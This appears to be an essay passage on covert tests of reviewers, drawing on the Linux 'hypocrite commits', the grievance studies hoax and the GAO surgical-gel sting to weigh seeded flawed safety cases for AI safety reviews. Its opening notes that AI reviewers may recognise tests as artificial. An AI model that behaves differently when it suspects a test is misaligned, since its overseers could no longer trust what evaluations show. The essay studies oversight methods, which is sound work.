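An AI reviewer may also suspect that a document is a test. METR expected Claude Opus 4.6 to recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, and a safety case from an unknown company about an unknown model could look just as artificial. Realistic background material would help make the case more believable. Asking the reviewer after the review whether it thinks the case is real might identify some of the times it still suspected a test.

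Running the same AI reviewer 100 times on one flawed case measures how consistent the reviewer is on that case. These runs are not 100 independent tests, because the reviewer could find that flaw every time and still miss the flaws in nine other cases. The n in the formulas should be the number of different cases.

### Testing all year round

The Houston laboratory aims to make mock cases about 5% of each department's work. The materials are mostly cheap, although blood samples cost nearly $29,000 in 2018. Hundl and colleagues think a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff. In return, the laboratory regularly gets results from ordinary working conditions.

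AI safety reviewers handle few documents. If a team reviewed 20 safety cases a year and 5% of them were tests, it would get about one deliberately flawed case a year. By the rule of three, it would need about 60 years without a miss to show that it overlooked fewer than 5% of flawed cases. Several developers and institutes could reach that number of tests sooner by sharing test cases and pooling their results, if their reviews were similar enough to combine. They would need to replace each case once its flaw became known.

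## When is it acceptable to deceive reviewers?

Anyone who slips a flawed document into a real review takes reviewers' time under false pretences. Testers can avoid most of the harm by asking reviewers months in advance whether they would accept an occasional flawed document. Academics who didn't ask have been penalised. In 2021 the Linux project banned contributions from an American university, and in 2019 another university barred a professor from much of his research.

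### Why not just tell them?

The usual argument for covert tests is that people behave differently when they expect a test. Laboratories in the 1970s made fewer errors on samples they knew were tests. But reviewers who agree to an occasional test may not be thinking about it months later. In Godlee's trial, the reviewers who did not know about the study performed about as well as those who did, although the groups were small.

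Covert tests are also easier to justify when the public depends on a review it can't check. According to Medical Device Daily (2009), Congress began investigating ethics boards in 2007 after learning that one board had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud. Patients in that study couldn't assess the board's work. Wilson (2019) gives an example from housing, where testers of different races posed as customers and exposed discrimination by the Trump Organization in the 1970s. The comparison is imperfect because those testers were looking for illegal conduct, and a referee who misses an error has broken no law.

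One objection to covert tests is that they take up reviewers' time. The BMJ's test papers took reviewers roughly 1,000 hours in the first round alone, though those reviewers had agreed to take part. Deception can also make reviewers distrust honest contributors, and false material can stay in circulation after the test. All three objections came up when researchers tested Linux's reviewers.

### The "hypocrite commits"

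Linux is a free operating system that runs many of the world's servers and phones. Anyone can propose a change, called a patch, to its core, the kernel, and developers called maintainers review it. In August 2020, Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota and his students sent maintainers deliberately flawed patches to see whether someone could sneak a security weakness into the kernel. They called these patches "hypocrite commits".

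The team sent five patches from two false accounts, according to an LWN report quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* (2021). One was an honest fix sent from the wrong account. Another was meant to contain a bug, but the researchers mistakenly made it valid. The other three contained real bugs, and maintainers accepted none of them, though not always because of the planted bug. Even if all three rejections count as detections, the true detection rate could be as low as 44%.

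Outside researchers complained to the conference that was due to publish the paper, but the case became widely known only in April 2021, when the group sent five more patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer, took these for another experiment and banned the whole university. The university later said that the patches were poor but honest work from another project. Some later accounts repeat Kroah-Hartman's mistake. *Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software sustainability* (2023), for example, states that the researchers kept submitting deliberately bad code after maintainers had told them to stop.

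After the hoax, maintainers could no longer tell whether a bad patch was a mistake or deliberate. They began to re-examine 190 other patches from the university, about 60 for each patch with a planted bug. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the final report thanked 85 developers for helping. None of the planted bugs had reached the kernel, so most of the harm came from the loss of trust.

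The department suspended the research on the day it learned the details, and the authors withdrew the paper. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), Lu and two of his students apologised for wasting maintainers' time. They said they had not asked permission because maintainers "would be on the lookout for the hypocrite patches".

This was a real difficulty, but the researchers could have asked the project's leaders, or invited maintainers to join a study lasting many months. The researchers had told the community about their findings before submitting the paper, but without identifying the patches.

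Lu approached the university's ethics board only after the controversy had begun. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* (2021) reported that the board thought projects like his did not need its review. Kroah-Hartman, who said he had been "researched on", was unhappy when he later heard this. Michael Oakes, the university's incoming interim vice-president for research, thought the department should have supervised the work, but agreed that the researchers should have asked for permission.

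One of the people who complained to the conference argued on LWN that wasted time is a harm, and that researchers can't approve their own experiments on people. He would allow deception only in rare cases, when asking for consent would ruin research of overriding public importance and an independent committee closely monitors it. This seems a better rule than the Minnesota board's, because whether an experiment involves computers has little to do with whether it deceives someone.

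The kernel community has since added *Researcher Guidelines* to the Linux kernel documentation. Under these rules, developers have consented to receive good-faith contributions, but not intentionally flawed ones. Researchers who want to experiment on developers need the explicit agreement of each person involved, so a project leader's permission is not enough.

### Was Boghossian's hoax research?

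Portland State University reached the opposite conclusion to Minnesota on a similar question. Peter Boghossian was the only one of the three people who wrote the grievance studies papers to hold a university post. PSU Vanguard's *Research misconduct findings for hoax articles prompt disciplinary review* (2019) reports that the university set up an investigating committee ten days after the hoax became public in October 2018.

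In November, the university's committee unanimously found that the dog park paper was "an unambiguous example of research data fabrication". In December, the university told Boghossian that the project also counted as research on human subjects, namely the editors and reviewers, and that he had broken its rules by not getting approval first.

In Areo, Boghossian's co-authors called the project an "audit", and other defenders said that nobody had ever treated journal editors and reviewers as human subjects. Alan Sokal, whose hoax helped inspire the project, wrote that Boghossian should face no disciplinary action. But Boghossian had described the papers as "reflexive ethnography", which makes it harder to argue that they were not research.

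Jeffrey Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, made the most careful defence of the hoaxers in *An exposé of lax publishing standards is not research misconduct* (2019). He argued that rules against fabrication are meant to stop researchers from misleading readers, whereas the hoaxers always intended to reveal the truth. Most of the specialists he consulted thought that Boghossian had needed ethics approval, but that most ethics boards would have given it and waived the requirement for reviewers' consent, so Flier considered the breach minor.

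His first argument is a reasonable defence against the charge of ordinary fraud, but readers of the dog park paper were misled until the hoax came out. A commenter on Flier's article agreed that the project might have been justified, but objected that Boghossian had made that decision himself. The commenter also thought the hoaxers should have withdrawn the papers before publication. An ethics board could have required that without preventing the test.

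The university ordered Boghossian to take training in the protection of human subjects, but he did not. In July 2019 it barred him from research on people and from sponsored research until he completed the training and met an administrator, The College Fix reported in *Portland State bans professor from research for getting 'grievance studies' hoaxes published* (2019). It also warned that he could lose his job if he did more research in the meantime. He resigned in September 2021, saying that the university had not protected him from harassment or defended free inquiry. The university said it had always been a welcoming home for free speech.

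His co-authors had no university employer, so no ethics board could discipline them for the same papers. Journalists such as Bohannon are in the same position. An AI company testing its own reviewers may be too, depending on local law and who funds the work. So the lack of an ethics ruling against a test is weak evidence that the test was ethical.

### A mandate from Congress

The GAO had better authority to deceive reviewers with its fake surgical gel than either group of academics had to deceive theirs. A House subcommittee had asked it to test the ethics boards, and Kutz testified that his team followed the quality standards for federal investigations.

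Coast IRB, the board that approved the gel trial, nevertheless called the test illegal. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009), the company accused the GAO of mail and wire fraud, and of breaking Virginia law by forging a medical licence. It said the affair had cost it more than $100,000 and that at least five employees had lost their jobs as a result. Its lawyer also argued that Congress had exceeded its constitutional powers. Congress and the GAO rejected this, and no court seems to have ruled on the complaint.

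The fraud charge looks weak, because American fraud law mainly covers schemes to take money or property, and the GAO wanted neither. The forged licence is harder to dismiss. A journalist or company that forged one without a request from Congress would take a much greater legal risk.

Coast's chief executive said that Congress should instead have called a conference of industry leaders to decide what needed fixing. A conference might have produced better rules, but it probably wouldn't have revealed that Coast's chair approved a trial without reading the whole plan. After the test, Coast promised to start checking licences and companies, a change that years of ordinary work had not brought about.

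The four tests differed in who approved them and what reviewers knew.

| Test | Who approved it beforehand | What reviewers knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *BMJ* training trial | The journal | The papers were part of a study |
| Grievance studies papers | Nobody outside the project | Nothing |
| Fake surgical gel | A congressional subcommittee | Nothing |
| Linux patches | No ethics board | Nothing |

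The *BMJ* trial was the least deceptive, because reviewers could decline to take part. Schroter and colleagues ran it as a single-blind trial, and some reviewers worked out that the errors were deliberate. The journal already controlled what happened to its reviews, so it could make sure nobody published the altered papers. Greenhalgh, who was probably in the covert group of Godlee's earlier trial, wrote a letter disputing what the results meant, but she did not complain in it about being deceived.

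### What could go wrong in AI safety

A false report about a dangerous capability could set off a real response. Suppose a tester sends a reviewer a report claiming that an invented model, Heron 2, gave a novice working instructions for making a virus. A conscientious reviewer might alert the government that evening.

Reviewers could also learn to ignore real warnings if too many tests contain false alarms. If an evaluator receives one genuine alarming report a year and a tester adds four false ones, 80% of the alarming reports will be false. Testers should therefore mostly use documents that are wrongly reassuring, and keep these documents away from anyone who could release a real model because of them.

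The law is another obstacle. Section 1001 of the US federal criminal code makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully give a federal agency materially false information. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect or misleading information. California's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to official filings, so it might also cover a false safety case that a developer sends only to an outside evaluator.

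A developer could reduce these risks by using an invented model and having the evaluator's managers approve the test beforehand. To test a government office, the developer would need written agreement from someone authorized to give it, and legal advice on whether that agreement was enough. Without that agreement, the developer shouldn't send false documents to a regulator.

Losing reviewers' trust does more damage when there are few reviewers. METR had six people inside Anthropic in October 2026. If two of them felt tricked and left, the team would lose a third of its members, and few people could replace them. Linux, by contrast, could call on 85 developers to clean up after its test.

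Fake papers could also end up in AI training data. The auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues showed that invented documents can change a model's behaviour. One fake paper among billions of pages would probably have far less effect, but an AI research agent could still find it online and cite it as evidence. Testers can largely prevent this by never making the paper public, which rules out conferences that post submissions online during review.

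### Would safeguards solve the problem?

Standing consent deals with the most serious objection. Reviewers agree to receive, say, up to two flawed documents over the next year, and can withdraw at any time. Many employers do something similar when they send staff fake phishing emails. One LWN commenter pointed out that a senior manager has normally approved such an exercise and that employees have accepted the terms of the company's computer system, but the Linux maintainers had not agreed to anything similar.

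Conferences could ask referees for consent when they sign up. Consent is less free when it is a condition of employment, so a developer should let members of its internal review team opt out without penalty. The results would then describe only the reviewers who stayed in, who might be more confident or more careful than their colleagues, so the tester should report how many declined.

An authorising body should decide whether a test is worth the trouble. The Minnesota and Portland State cases suggest that a university ethics board is not always enough, since one board saw nothing to review and the other saw a clear violation. For AI safety, the body could include an experienced reviewer, a lawyer and someone independent of both the tester and the team under test. It should first ask whether an announced test would answer the same question. It could also require the tester to pay reviewers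 for their time, as another commenter on LWN proposed for the kernel developers.

The tester could also keep a sealed register by giving a trusted outsider a dated copy of each flawed document. If the Minnesota team had done this, maintainers could have quickly found out which patches were deliberately flawed. Instead, they searched through years of contributions, and even their final report missed an email address that a visiting student had used for four other patches. The university supplied the address in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

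A register would also stop a developer who lied in a real safety case from later claiming it was a test. But a sealed file doesn't help a reviewer who is about to call the government, so someone must be available at all hours to say whether an alarming document is real. Reviewers could misuse this service to identify ordinary tests, so that person should answer only when a reviewer is about to take urgent action.

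The deadline for disclosure should depend on what people might do with the document. If it could affect a release decision, the tester should reveal the flaw before anyone makes that decision. For a conference paper, the tester should tell the organisers before publication, as Bohannon did when he withdrew each paper after acceptance. Reviewers should then learn what they missed, even though the tester can't safely use that document again. Avoiding the work of writing another would be a poor reason to prolong the deception.

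Reporting results by system instead of by person protects individuals, but it works badly in small groups. The Minnesota researchers delayed releasing their patches because the public message board would have revealed who had reviewed them. If a two-person team misses a flaw, colleagues will know who was responsible. Pooling results from several organisations would help, but would also hide which organisation had a problem.

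*Individual context-free online community health indicators fail to identify open source software sustainability* offers a model for low-risk research. The researchers got consent from a leader of each project, posted a prominent notice, and published results only for whole projects. Those steps would not be enough for a deceptive test under the Linux rules, which require each developer's agreement.

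Organisations have a weaker claim to anonymity than their staff. Kutz identified the three ethics boards only by number in his testimony, but Coast had already gone public and the committee named the company at the hearing. The regulator and the patients in Coast's other studies had a strong interest in knowing that it had approved a non-existent product. If an AI evaluator failed a well-designed test as badly, the testers should promptly tell the developers and officials who relied on its reviews, and should name it publicly after giving it a short time to respond.
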